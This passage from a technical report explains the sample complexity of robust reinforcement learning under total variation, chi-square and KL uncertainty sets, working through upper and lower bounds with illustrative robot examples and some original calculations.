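At p = 0.01, the chi-square set amplifies the error in the probability about six times, yet the error in the robust value is a sixth of the error in the nominal value. As with total variation, the robust value is less sensitive because the robot falls after about nine steps instead of 100. The chi-square value therefore needs about 35 times fewer samples than the nominal value to reach a given accuracy.

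At p = 0.0001 the comparison reverses. The worst-case probability of falling is only about 0.01, so the robot lasts for about 100 steps even in the worst case, and an error that the set has amplified about 51 times accumulates over the whole effective horizon. Estimating the chi-square value takes about 170 times more samples than estimating the nominal one. The radius and the discount factor are the same for both robots, so calculating how many more samples robustness requires takes bounds that cover every nominal kernel and every step of the horizon.

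## Total variation sets need no more samples than the nominal problem

With a total variation set, a robot that can only walk needed fewer samples for its robust value than for its nominal value, whether its chance of falling was 0.01 or 0.0001. These are only two of infinitely many nominal kernels. Shi and colleagues settled the hardest case with upper and lower bounds that match, up to constants and logarithms, at

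SA / ((1−γ)² max{1−γ, σ} ε²).

The nominal benchmark is SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, and the robust problem needs (1−γ)/max{1−γ, σ} times as many. This ratio is 1 when σ is at most 1−γ, and beyond that it falls in proportion to 1/σ. With γ = 0.99, the ratio is about 1 for any radius up to 0.01 and about 1/10 at σ = 0.1. In the example with 1,000 states and 10 actions, a radius of 0.1 lowers the requirement at ε = 1 from ten billion samples to one billion. Chen and colleagues give the same bounds in their November 2026 monograph.

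The upper bound holds for every σ between 0 and 1 and every γ of at least 1/4, if ε is at most 1/√max{1−γ, σ}. With γ = 0.99, this limit is 10 for σ up to 0.01 and 3.2 for σ = 0.1. The lower bound requires γ to be at least 1/2, σ to be at most 1−c₀ and ε to be at most c₀/(256(1−γ)), where c₀ is a constant no larger than 1/8. With γ = 0.99, it therefore applies only when ε is below about 0.05. At ε = 1, the upper bound guarantees the tenfold reduction, but the lower bound does not rule out a larger one.

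A sample large enough for a small error is also large enough for a bigger one. The upper bound therefore shows that the robust problem needs no more samples than the nominal one, up to constant and logarithmic factors, for every ε up to 1/√(1−γ), which is 10 in the example. For larger errors, the nominal benchmark drops below 1/(1−γ)² draws per state–action pair, the smallest sample size the robust theorem covers, and the comparison remains open.

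In the abstract of the *Operations Research* version, Shi and colleagues write that the robust requirement is "always smaller" than the ordinary one. This overstates the theorem, because the two requirements are the same up to constants when σ is at most 1−γ. The result also depends on discounting. For rewards averaged over an unlimited time, *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds an additional term when ε is small.

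### A narrower range of values

Large total variation sets reduce the requirement because they push the values of different states closer together. To see why, imagine that an adversary chooses the worst kernel. Fix any policy, and let M and m be its highest and lowest robust values over all states. From any state, the adversary can take probability σ away from the nominal next states and put it on the state with value m. The remaining probability, 1−σ, leads to states worth at most M, so the average next value is at most (1−σ)M + σm. Since the reward is at most 1,

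M ≤ 1 + γ(1−σ)M + γσm.

Collecting the terms in M and subtracting (1−γ+γσ)m from both sides gives

M − m ≤ (1 − (1−γ)m) / (1−γ+γσ) ≤ 1 / (1−γ+γσ).

The last denominator is at least γ(1−γ) and at least γσ, so the span M − m is at most 1/(γ max{1−γ, σ}), which is the form Shi and colleagues use.

A robot that starts in the best state keeps its lead over one that starts in the worst state for only about 1/σ steps, because the adversary can send it to the worst state with probability σ at every step. The lead is worth at most 1 per step, so at most about 1/σ in total. In an ordinary MDP, the lead can last for the whole effective horizon. The table shows the effect for γ = 0.99, where the span of an ordinary policy can reach 100.

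| Radius σ | Largest possible span | Price of robustness | Largest ε in the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 1/10 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1/50 | 1.4 |

The argument holds for every policy and every nominal kernel, even if the simulator never reaches the worst state. It relies on the adversary being able to send the process there. A chi-square set does not allow this, because it contains no kernel with transitions that are impossible in the simulator.

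### Less variance to accumulate

The sampling error in one update is roughly the standard deviation of the next state's value divided by √N, and a small span H keeps this standard deviation small. By the Bellman equation, a state's value is the reward, which is at most 1, plus the discounted average value of the next state. A robot can therefore lose only about 1 in value per step on average. If a fall lowers the value by the full H, falls can happen at most about once every H steps, and the variance of the next value is about H² × 1/H = H.

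The exact argument measures all values from the lowest one. Let V′(s) be the value of state s minus m, and let s′ be the next state under the worst kernel. The variance of V′(s′) is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Using the Bellman equation to rewrite the second part gives

Var ≤ E[V′(s′)²] − V′(s)²/γ + 2H/γ².

The next step is to sum these variances along a path, with weight γ^t for the variance t steps ahead. Each state's squared value appears once as the next state and once as the current state, and the two terms cancel. Only the starting state's term remains, and it is negative. The total is therefore at most 2H/(γ²(1−γ)), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the discounted sum of the standard deviations is at most √(2H)/(γ(1−γ)). Shi and colleagues have 8 in place of 2 because they bound the size of the remaining term instead of dropping it.

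With γ = 0.99, this sum is at most about 1,430 when the span is 100 and about 430 when the span is 9.2. Dividing by √N gives an accumulated error of about 1.4 for both an ordinary learner with a million draws per pair and a robust learner with 100,000. In general, setting √H/((1−γ)√N) equal to ε gives N = H/((1−γ)²ε²). Replacing H with its largest value, 1/max{1−γ, σ}, gives the rate in the theorem.

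The remaining difficulty is that the samples come from the nominal row while the path follows the worst row, and the variance of the next value can differ between the two. Shi and colleagues show that the variances differ by at most 2σH². Since H is at most 1/(γσ), this bound is at most 2H/γ, which is of no larger order than the variance itself. At σ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the variances differ by at most 17. If the span H could still reach 100, the bound would be 2,000.

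### Overestimates and underestimates

Apart from the planning error, the loss of the plug-in algorithm DRVI comes from errors in estimating the robust values of two policies, the truly best one and the one DRVI returns. The proof has to bound overestimates and underestimates separately.

In the ordinary problem, the gap between a policy's estimated value V̂ and its true value V is a sum of one-step errors along the path that the policy follows, whether V̂ is too high or too low. In the robust problem, the worst kernel depends on the values, so it may differ between V̂ and V. Shi and colleagues use the fact that the average of V̂ under any permitted kernel is at least as high as its average under the worst kernel for V̂. They bound an overestimate by following the worst kernel for V, which can only make the bound larger, and an underestimate by following the worst kernel for V̂. The error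 is at most the larger of the two sums.

Shi and colleagues can also choose which value function appears in the one-step errors. For the true optimal policy, they use its true value, which does not depend on the samples. For the returned policy, they use its estimated value, which is nearly equal to the optimal value of the empirical problem. That value depends on the samples, so they need the leave-one-out argument here.

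In that argument, a state s leads only back to itself and gives a fixed reward u, so the samples drawn at s affect the values only through u. The right u is the estimated value of s minus γ times the worst-case next value when the nominal transition stays in s. An error in u changes the values by at most 1/(1−γ) times that error, so a fine grid of u values covers all cases.

With γ = 0.99 and a million draws per pair, the grid has about 300 million points, and only the logarithm of that number, about 20, enters the sample requirement. The earlier proofs used a grid over all value functions. With 1,000 states and the same fineness, the logarithm of that grid's size would be about 20,000.

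The limit on ε in the upper bound comes from another step. The variance argument requires the values to satisfy the Bellman equation for the kernel that generates the path, but they do not for one of the two paths. Correcting this adds the unknown error to the right-hand side, multiplied by 2√(L/N)/(1−γ), where L is a logarithmic factor. The proof requires N to be at least 16L/(1−γ)², so that the multiplier is at most one half and moving the term to the left-hand side at most doubles the bound.

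### Two models that look alike

The lower bound uses two robust MDPs that differ only in which of two actions is better. Suppose a fallen robot can try to get up by rolling or by pushing. It earns 1 per step while upright and nothing while fallen, and in the simulator it never falls again once it is up. In the first model, rolling succeeds with probability 0.106 and pushing with probability 0.105. In the second model, these probabilities are swapped. The construction comes from Shi and colleagues, and the numbers were calculated for this report with γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1.

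In the worst case, the probability of success drops by 0.1 for both ways of getting up, to 0.006 and 0.005, and an upright robot falls with probability 0.1 at each step. When the robot starts on the floor, the better action has a robust value of 5.17 and the worse one 4.34. The difference of 0.001 between the two probabilities thus changes the robust value by 0.82, or 16 per cent. In the simulator itself, the same difference changes the value only from 91.30 to 91.22.

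To see where the rate comes from, let Δ be the difference between the two probabilities. The value of being upright is about 1/σ higher than the value of being on the floor. The robot spends most of its time on the floor, so it tries to get up about 1/(1−γ) times within the effective horizon. Choosing the worse action therefore lowers the value by about Δ/((1−γ)σ), and this loss is ε when Δ = (1−γ)σε. The outcome of one attempt has a variance of about σ, so telling the two actions apart takes about σ/Δ² draws, which is 1/((1−γ)²σε²).

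The formal proof uses a good learner to test which model produced the data. Suppose that, in each model, a learner finds a policy within ε of the best with probability greater than 7/8. Shi and colleagues set Δ so that choosing the wrong action with probability x lowers the value by at least 2εx. The learner's policy must then choose the right action at least half the time, so the model can be identified from the policy with probability greater than 7/8. But any test has an error probability of at least ¼ exp(−NK) in at least one of the models, where K is the sum of the KL divergences between the two models' rows for rolling and for pushing. If NK is less than log 2, this probability is at least 1/8, so no such learner exists. For the robot, NK stays below log 2 up to about 65,000 draws of each action.

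Yang and colleagues used the same hard model for every radius, a robot that stayed down once it fell, and large sets made that model easy. In the newer model, the robot keeps trying to get up, so the difference matters throughout the effective horizon. Shi and colleagues also set the nominal chance of getting up slightly above the radius σ, so the worst case removes most of that chance but not all. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, this makes the lower bound 1,000 times higher than Yang and colleagues' bound.

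The lower bound contains the factor SA because the theorem assumes N draws from every state–action pair. The two models differ in only two of these pairs, so a learner that knew the construction and could choose its own queries would sample only those two. The theorem does not give the same lower bound for learners that choose where to sample, but the comparison with an ordinary learner that uses the same table of samples still holds.

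### In what sense the robust problem is easier

The theorem compares the hardest problems of a given size, so it does not imply that adding a total variation set makes every simulator easier to learn from. For the fallen robot, the same change in the chance of getting up affects the robust value about 11 times as much as the nominal value, so estimating the robust value to the same accuracy takes about 120 times as many samples. The price of robustness can still be below one because the nominal problem is much harder for other nominal kernels than for this robot's.

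The saving may also be much smaller than the formula suggests. Suppose the chance of getting up is whatever makes the robot's value hardest to estimate. With γ = 0.99, the robust problem at σ = 0.1 then needs about 70 per cent as many samples as the ordinary one, although the formula gives 10 per cent. With γ = 0.999 it needs about 8 per cent, and the formula gives 1 per cent. The formula correctly predicts that the saving grows with the horizon, but it omits a constant that is about 7 or 8 here. The proofs are far too loose to determine such constants. The upper bound of Shi and colleagues alone includes a factor of about 2.3 million.

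A further reservation concerns the accuracy ε, which is the same absolute number in both problems although the robust values lie in a narrower range. Suppose instead that ε must be a fixed fraction κ of the largest possible span. The following calculation is original and comes from none of the papers. For σ above 1−γ, the largest span is about 1/(1−γ) in the ordinary problem and about 1/σ in the robust one, so the two target errors are κ/(1−γ) and κ/σ. Substituting them into the two rates gives

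ordinary: SA / ((1−γ)κ²), robust: SA σ / ((1−γ)²κ²).

The ratio is now σ/(1−γ), the inverse of the earlier one. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the robust problem needs ten times as many samples as the ordinary one instead of a tenth as many. For κ = 0.4 per cent, the target error is 0.4 for the ordinary problem and 0.04 for the robust one, and the formulas give 6.25 million and 62.5 million draws per pair, respectively.

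The theorems support this calculation only for some values of κ. The robust upper bound applies if κ is at most √σ, or 32 per cent at σ = 0.1. Proving that robustness requires extra samples also takes the robust lower bound, which applies only if κ is at most c₀σ/(256(1−γ)), or about 0.49 per cent at γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1. The example with κ = 0.4 per cent is within both limits. At κ = 1 per cent the formulas still give a factor of ten, but the lower bound no longer applies, so the need for extra samples is unproved.

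The span is not always the right scale for ε, however, because it measures how much the starting state matters under one policy, and the difference between two policies can be far larger. Suppose that in the simulator rolling always gets the robot up, while pushing works with probability 0.1. With σ = 0.1, the worst-case probabilities fall to 0.9 for rolling and 0 for pushing, and the robust values from the floor are 89.1 and 0. But under the policy that rolls, being upright is worth only 1 more than being on the floor. The largest loss from choosing a bad policy is of order 1/(1−γ) in both problems unless σ is close to 1. If ε is a fixed fraction of that loss, the saving in samples returns.

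Whether the same absolute ε gives a fair comparison depends on what the reward represents. If one unit of reward is one parcel delivered, an error of one parcel matters equally in both problems, so the comparison is fair. But a designer who needs to distinguish good starting states from bad ones has to resolve smaller differences in the robust problem, and the saving in samples disappears.

### Radii close to 1

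The adversary can send the process to its worst state with probability σ at every step, or about σ/(1−γ) times per effective horizon. For radii above 1−γ, the robust problem needs the nominal number of samples divided by this number. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the learner needs a tenth of the samples because it is preparing for an environment that can send it to the worst state about ten times in 100 steps. If the designer expects less than one such disruption per horizon, robustness does not reduce the number of samples needed.

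At σ = 1, the uncertainty set contains every possible kernel. The adversary sends the process to the worst state whatever the policy does, so the best policy takes the action with the largest immediate reward. The rewards are known, so the learner needs no samples. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, and ignoring constants, the upper bound is still about 10,000 draws per pair as σ approaches 1. The lower bound requires σ to be at most 1−c₀ and is proportional to c₀, so it shrinks to zero as σ approaches 1.

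Well before that point, the future has little influence on the choice of action. The future values of two actions can differ only through the probability 1−σ that the adversary leaves in place, and the span limits this difference to at most γ(1−σ)/(1−γ+γσ). With γ = 0.99, this is 8.2 at σ = 0.1, 0.98 at σ = 0.5 and 0.05 at σ = 0.95. At σ = 0.95, an action whose immediate reward is 0.06 higher than any other's is therefore optimal whatever next states the simulator returns. Transitions still matter when actions have equal or nearly equal rewards, as they do for the fallen robot.

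The robot that can walk or shuffle shows how poor such a policy can be. With γ = 0.9 and σ = 0.9, walking has a robust value of 1 and shuffling about 0.66, so the robust policy is to walk. It chooses the riskier action because the set includes floors on which even a shuffling robot falls nine times out of ten, and shuffling gains almost nothing there. On the simulated floor, this policy earns 5.26, whereas shuffling would earn 6.

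Shi and colleagues acknowledge that only a limited range of radii is reasonable for any given MDP, and they suggest studying sample requirements that depend on the particular MDP. Such an analysis would have to exclude uncertainty sets so large that the robust policy is no longer worth learning. The current formula predicts the largest reductions in sample size for these sets.

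## Chi-square sets can need many times more samples

A larger total variation set never makes the learner's task substantially harder, but a larger chi-square set can multiply the number of samples it needs. Chen and colleagues give the current bounds in their monograph and credit them to Shi and colleagues. For a chi-square set of radius σ, the plug-in algorithm DRVI finds an ε-optimal robust policy from

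SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) × (1 + max{√σ, σ}/(1−γ))

samples, up to constants and logarithms. No method can succeed on every problem with substantially fewer than

SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) × (1 + σ/(1−γ)).

Both formulas begin with the nominal benchmark, so the last factor in each bounds the ratio of samples needed with robustness to samples needed without it. The table gives these factors for γ = 0.99. To illustrate each radius, it also gives the highest chance of falling that the set allows for a robot with a 1 per cent chance of falling in simulation.

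| Radius σ | Worst-case chance of falling | Price, lower bound | Price, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.1% | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 2 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 11 | 33 |
| 1 | 11% | 101 | 101 |
| 10 | 32% | 1,001 | 1,001 |

The upper and lower bounds agree when σ is at most about (1−γ)², where robust learning needs about as many samples as standard learning, and when σ is at least about 1, where it needs about σ/(1−γ) times as many. In the example with 1,000 states and 10 actions, the requirement at ε = 1 rises from ten billion samples to about a trillion at a radius of 1 and about ten trillion at a radius of 10. For radii between (1−γ)² and 1, the upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of at most √(1/(1−γ)), which is 10 at γ = 0.99. The largest ratio at that γ is about 5.5, near σ = 0.01, where robust learning needs between 2 and 11 times as many samples as standard learning.

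All these figures leave out constants, which Chen and colleagues do not specify. At σ = 1, the ratio of robust to standard sample requirements grows in proportion to the effective horizon, from about 10 at γ = 0.9 to about 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

The theorems cover nearly every accuracy ε of interest. The upper bound holds for every radius σ, for γ of at least 1/4, and for every ε up to 1/(1−γ), the largest value a policy can have. The lower bound requires γ to be at least 3/4 and ε to be at most a small constant times 1/(1−γ). Neither range of ε shrinks as σ grows, unlike the range for the total variation upper bound.

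For radii between (1−γ)² and 1−γ, the lower bound on the ratio of robust to ordinary sample requirements is only about 1, so nobody has proved that chi-square robustness needs more samples there. In the abstract of the *Operations Research* version, Shi and colleagues write that the chi-square requirement "far exceeds" the ordinary one. Their April 2024 wording, "can often far exceed", fits the theorems better.

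### Frequent success in the simulator, rare success in the worst case

The hard problems again involve the fallen robot, which can try to get up by rolling or pushing. Unlike a total variation set, a chi-square set contains no kernel in which the upright robot falls, because the simulator never produces that transition. The upright state therefore keeps its full value of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, and only the fallen robot's chance of getting up is uncertain.

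If an attempt succeeds with probability g in the simulator, its worst-case chance of success is

g − √(σg(1−g)),

which reaches zero at g = σ/(1+σ). As with total variation, Shi and colleagues set the simulated chance close to the point where the worst case removes it entirely. At σ = 1, the attempt then works about half the time in the simulator, and at σ = 10 about ten times out of eleven.

The next table, calculated for this report, shows how this affects the learner. In every row, the simulated chances are set so that the worst-case chance of success is 0.010 for rolling and 0.005 for pushing. The robot's robust value on the floor is then about 50 if it rolls and 33 if it pushes, whatever the radius. The last column gives the number of draws at which the standard error of an estimated chance equals the difference between the two actions. Telling the actions apart reliably takes several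 times as many draws.

| Problem | Simulated chance, rolling | Simulated chance, pushing | Draws of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 300 |
| Chi-square, σ = 1 | 0.5099 | 0.5050 | 10,000 |
| Chi-square, σ = 10 | 0.9109 | 0.9100 | 100,000 |
| Chi-square, σ = 100 | 0.9903 | 0.9902 | 1,000,000 |

At σ = 10, the two actions' nominal values differ by only about 0.001, so an ordinary learner could choose either. The robust learner has to find the better one, because the wrong choice lowers its robust value by 17 units.

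The general rate follows from the same reasoning. Near g = σ/(1+σ), changing the simulated chance by a small amount Δ changes the worst-case chance by about (1+σ)Δ/2. If the worst-case chance is of the same order as 1−γ, the robot's value changes by about (1+σ)Δ/(1−γ)², leaving out a constant. The wrong action therefore costs about ε when Δ is of order (1−γ)²ε/(1+σ). The outcome of one simulated attempt has a variance of about σ/(1+σ)². Dividing this by Δ² gives

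σ / ((1−γ)⁴ε²)

draws, which is the nominal benchmark for one state–action pair multiplied by σ/(1−γ).

### What small probabilities contribute

Chen and colleagues attribute the extra samples to amplified estimation errors. For the fallen robot, the amplification factor is (1+σ)/2. At σ = 1 this factor is 1, so an error in the simulated chance causes an equally large error in the worst-case chance. Neither outcome of an attempt is rare, yet the robust learner needs over 30 times as many draws as the ordinary one.

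The increase at σ = 1 comes from a mismatch between the data and the worst case. A robot's value is most sensitive to its chance of getting up when that chance is about 1−γ. In the ordinary problem, an attempt with that chance almost always fails, so its outcome has a variance of only about 0.01, and a few hundred draws are enough to estimate the chance well. In the robust problem, the value depends on a worst-case chance of 1 per cent, but the simulated attempts succeed about half the time, so their outcomes have a variance of 0.25. The learner therefore needs more draws to estimate the simulator's success rate with the precision required for a rare event.

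At larger radii, the hard problem does need a small transition probability. The simulated attempt fails with probability about 1/(1+σ), which is 9 per cent at σ = 10 and 1 per cent at σ = 100. In the last row of the table, the learner must distinguish a failure rate of 0.970 per cent from one of 0.980 per cent. Because failures are rare, each draw has lower variance, but the amplification factor of about 50 more than offsets this. The error in the worst-case chance after N draws is about ½√(σ/N) at every radius, the same as for a robot that rarely falls.

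### Radii between the two regimes

The remaining gap between the bounds probably comes from the proof of the upper bound. The following argument is original and is only a sketch.

As in the total variation proof, the variance of the next state's value can differ between the nominal and worst-case rows. The difference is at most 2H² times the total variation distance between them, where H is the span of the value function. This is harmless for total variation sets because H is small, but in a chi-square problem H can be as large as 1/(1−γ).

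Two rows at chi-square divergence σ have a total variation distance of at most √σ/2, so their variances differ by at most √σH². Adding this amount to the ordinary variance produces a price of 1 + √σ/(1−γ), which is exactly the upper bound for σ below 1. But a more careful use of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

nominal standard deviation ≤ worst-case standard deviation + √σ × H.

When γ = 0.99, σ = 0.01 and H = 100, the variance under the worst-case kernel averages about 100 per step, so a typical standard deviation is 10. The cruder bound allows a nominal variance of 1,100, which is 11 times the typical variance in an ordinary problem. The sharper bound allows a standard deviation of 20, so the variance can be at most 400, or four times the ordinary one.

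In general, the sharper inequality replaces √σ/(1−γ) with a term of order σ/(1−γ). Estimating the standard deviation in the chi-square penalty adds another error term of that order. The sum has the same form as the lower bound at every radius. A full proof would also have to account for the learner computing its values from the same samples it uses to estimate the kernel. If that step works as it does for total variation, the factor by which robustness multiplies the number of samples needed is a small multiple of 2 at σ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, and about 1 for every radius up to 1−γ.

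### How the bounds improved

In 2021, Panaganti and Kalathil split the one-step error for chi-square sets into an error in an average and an error in a standard deviation. They bounded the second error with a concentration inequality for variances.

The 2023 conference version removed the extra factor of S from the early upper bounds. In the abstract, Shi and colleagues describe the chi-square result as tight up to polynomial factors of the effective horizon, with linear growth as the radius tends to infinity. Their April 2024 text put the upper bound at (1+σ)/(1−γ) times the benchmark. At γ = 0.99, this was 100 times the benchmark for the smallest radii, where the robust problem is almost the same as the ordinary one, and the current upper bound corrects this.

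The lower bound of April 2024 rose, fell and rose again as the radius σ grew. It equalled the benchmark for radii below about 1−γ. Between there and about 1/(1−γ), it was σ/((1−γ)(1+σ)⁴) times the benchmark, and beyond that it grew in proportion to σ. At γ = 0.99, it rose to about 10 times the benchmark near σ = 1/3, then fell to 7 per cent of it at σ = 10 and a ten-thousandth of it near σ = 100. It then rose again, but reached the benchmark only at σ = 1,000,000. At σ = 10, the number of samples needed could have been anywhere from 0.07 to 1,100 times the benchmark.

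The dip did not mean that problems with moderately large chi-square sets were easier. The old formula results if the simulated chance of getting up exceeds σ/(1+σ) by about 1−γ at every radius. At σ = 10 and γ = 0.99, the amplification then gives a worst-case chance of about 0.057, so the robot still gets up after about 18 attempts on average, and the choice between rolling and pushing matters little. Reducing the excess to about 2(1−γ)/(1+σ) keeps the worst-case chance near 1−γ, and the dip disappears. This reconstruction is this report's own arithmetic, but it reproduces the old formula with the larger excess and the current one with the smaller.

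### When no probability is very small

The lower bound grows without limit as the radius σ increases because the nominal kernel can change with σ. The hard problem at σ = 1,000 includes a failure with probability of about one in a thousand. Many simulators have no transitions that rare, so it matters whether the bound still grows when the smallest non-zero probability, p_min, stays fixed.

It does not. A row that moves to one particular next state with certainty has a chi-square divergence of 1/p − 1 from the nominal row, where p is the nominal probability of that state. No distribution over the possible next states is further away than the one that always picks the rarest. Once σ reaches

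1/p_min − 1,

the set therefore contains every distribution over the next states that the simulator can produce, and a larger radius adds nothing. With p_min = 0.01, this happens at σ = 99. KL sets have a corresponding threshold of log(1/p_min), which *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* uses in a lower-bound proof.

Beyond the threshold, the worst case always moves to the worst possible next state, so the exact probabilities no longer matter. The learner can calculate the best robust policy exactly once it has seen each possible transition. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and p_min = 0.01, about 1,600 draws per state–action pair are enough to see every transition with probability 0.9. This estimate is this report's own calculation and assumes that the learner knows σ is above the threshold. The ordinary problem needs about a million draws per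 pair at ε = 1, and the general chi-square formula gives about ten billion at σ = 100.

For kernels with no probability below 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the ratio of robust to standard sample requirements climbs to around 10,000 as the radius σ approaches 99, then falls far below 1. Chi-square uncertainty can therefore reduce the sample requirement when the minimum probability, p_min, is fixed and the radius is large enough. Chen and colleagues write that it "never reduces" the requirement, which is true of the hardest problems when probabilities can be arbitrarily small.

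Few designers would want a radius beyond the threshold, because the resulting policy treats a 1 per cent chance of falling as a certainty. The hard problems have radii only just below the threshold. At σ = 10, rolling succeeds 91 per cent of the time in the simulator, but the robust policy has to allow for a success rate of 1 per cent. The 1,000-fold increase in samples therefore provides protection against an environment that bears little resemblance to the simulator. At σ = 0.1, where a 1 per cent chance of falling can rise only to 4 per cent, the increase is between 11-fold and 33-fold.

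### A smaller set that needs more samples

Set size does not explain why chi-square sets can need more samples, since a chi-square set can lie entirely inside a total variation set. In another calculation made for this report, the chi-square set of radius 0.04 lies inside the total variation set of radius 0.1 around the same kernel, because a chi-square radius of σ limits the total variation distance to at most √σ/2. The boundaries touch for a fair coin, where changing the chance of heads from 0.5 to 0.4 gives a chi-square divergence of exactly 0.04 and a total variation distance of exactly 0.1. For a 1 per cent chance of falling, the total variation set allows an increase to 11 per cent, but the chi-square set allows an increase only to 3 per cent.

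At γ = 0.99, the total variation set needs about a tenth of the nominal number of samples, and the chi-square set needs 5 to 21 times the nominal number. The chi-square set, though smaller, therefore needs 50 to 210 times as many samples as the total variation set. In the example with 1,000 states and ε = 1, that is 50 to 210 billion samples instead of one billion.

The constants in the theorems are too loose to prove a ratio of 50 at this horizon. But with both radii unchanged, the lower end of the range rises to about 4,100 at γ = 0.999 and about 400,000 at γ = 0.9999. It grows with the square of the effective horizon, so for a long enough horizon it exceeds any constant and any logarithmic factor.

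The fallen robot shows how a larger set can need fewer samples. Suppose that rolling succeeds with probability 0.056 in the simulator and pushing with probability 0.048. In the chi-square set of radius 0.04, the worst-case probabilities are about 0.010 and 0.005, and the robust values on the floor are about 50 and 34. The learner has to tell two similar probabilities apart, and choosing the wrong action lowers the robust value by about 16. In the larger total variation set of radius 0.1, the worst case reduces both probabilities to zero. The robot then stays on the floor whatever it does, so both actions have a robust value of 0 and the learner needs no samples to choose between them.

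## KL sets and the role of rare transitions

The bounds for total variation and chi-square sets hold for every nominal kernel, however small its transition probabilities. The bounds for KL sets also depend on p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability of the nominal kernel. A KL set of modest radius can include kernels under which a failure with a nominal probability of one in a thousand becomes likely, so the learner needs an accurate estimate of the probability of an event it seldom observes.

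### Exponential weights on bad outcomes

For a KL set, as for the other two, duality turns the search for the worst row into a search over a single number, here λ:

min over p of Σ p(s′) V(s′) = max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −λ log Σ p⁰(s′) e^(−V(s′)/λ) − λσ ].

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, by Wang, Deng, Bastian and Zou (November 2026), also gives the worst-case transition row. Each next state has a probability proportional to p⁰(s′) e^(−V(s′)/λ), with λ at its optimal value. If two states have the same p⁰, one whose value is lower by λ therefore gets about 2.7 times the probability of the other, and one whose value is lower by 5λ gets about 150 times. As λ approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the lowest-value next state with p⁰(s′) > 0.

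Suppose that a robot's next state is worth 100 if it stays upright and 0 if it falls, and that it falls with nominal probability 0.001. For a KL set with σ = 1, the best λ is about 17.7. In the worst case, the weight of a fall grows about 280-fold relative to that of staying upright, which raises the probability of a fall from 0.1 to 22 per cent and lowers the average value from 99.9 to 77.9. A chi-square set of the same radius raises the probability of a fall only to 3.3 per cent. KL sets allow much larger increases in the probability of rare events because raising such a probability from p to q adds only about q log(q/p) to the KL divergence, but about (q−p)²/p to the chi-square divergence.

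Errors in the estimated probability of a fall also matter more. Near p = 0.001, a small error in p causes an error about 39 times as large in the worst-case probability. With a million draws, the typical error in the worst-case probability is about 0.0012. It rises to 0.0021 if p is 0.0001, and to 0.0039 if p is 0.00001, because the amplification in a KL set grows faster than the sampling noise shrinks. For a chi-square set of radius 1, the typical error stays at about 0.0005. These figures are this report's own calculations, but they agree with the warning in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Si, 2025) that the error can shrink arbitrarily slowly if p_min has no lower limit.

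### From exponential factors to powers of p_min

The KL bound of Panaganti and Kalathil contains the factor exp(1/(1−γ)), which is about 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99. They point out that an earlier bound by Zhou and colleagues had the same factor hidden in a constant. The factor seems to come from the dual formula, where values can be as large as 1/(1−γ), so e^(−V/λ) can be as small as e^(−1/(λ(1−γ))). Dividing by this minimum in a proof makes the error bound exponential in the horizon. A proof that uses p_min can avoid this exponential dependence, because the average of e^(−V/λ) is at least p_min times its largest term.

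The table gives the main upper bounds as multiples of the nominal benchmark. The last column gives their values for 1,000 states, γ = 0.99, p_min = 0.001 and σ = 1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Upper bound | Multiple of the benchmark | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Panaganti and Kalathil | S exp(1/(1−γ)) / ((1−γ)σ²) | about 10⁴⁸ |
| Yang and colleagues | S / ((1−γ)σ²p_min²) | 10¹¹ |
| Shi and Chi | 1 / ((1−γ)σp_min) | 100,000 |
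| Li, Wang and Si | 1 / ((1−γ)p_min) | 100,000 |
| Wang, Deng and colleagues, σ of at least 1 | 1/p_min + e^σ/(1−γ) | 1,300 |

Shi and Chi's 2022 bound removed the factor S and one factor of 1/p_min, but it still grew without limit as the radius σ approached zero. Li, Wang and Si removed the dependence on the radius, proving a bound of SA/(p_min(1−γ)⁴ε²) for s-rectangular sets. In the example, this bound is still 100,000 times the benchmark when the radius is so small that the robust problem is practically the ordinary one.

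The exponential factor was only partly a weakness of the proofs, as another original calculation shows. Suppose that one action always brings a robot to permanent safety, worth 100, while another wrecks it with probability e^(−50). With γ = 0.99 and σ = 1, the worst-case chance of a wreck is about 2.2 per cent, so choosing the wrong action lowers the worst-case value by about 2.2. The learner can tell the actions apart only after seeing a wreck, which takes around 5 × 10²¹ draws. If transitions can be arbitrarily rare, the number of draws needed is therefore at least of order exp(σ/(2(1−γ)ε)). For simulators with a moderate p_min, though, Yang and colleagues were right to call the exponential factor a misconception.

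### Learning without storing a model

All these methods first estimate the kernel. Q-learning, a model-free alternative, stores only an estimated value for each state–action pair and updates it as samples arrive. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, it stores 10,000 numbers instead of up to ten million transition frequencies.

In the ordinary problem, the value of a single sampled next state is correct on average, so one draw is enough for an update. The KL update contains the logarithm of an average, and estimating that average from a few draws gives a systematic error. Wang, Si and colleagues nevertheless obtained a bound of SA/(p_min⁶(1−γ)⁵ε²) for a robust version of Q-learning in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023). In *Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023), the same team reduced the power of p_min from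 6 to 3 and removed one factor of 1/(1−γ). Their algorithm does this by estimating the update accurately at a reference point and then estimating only the changes from it.

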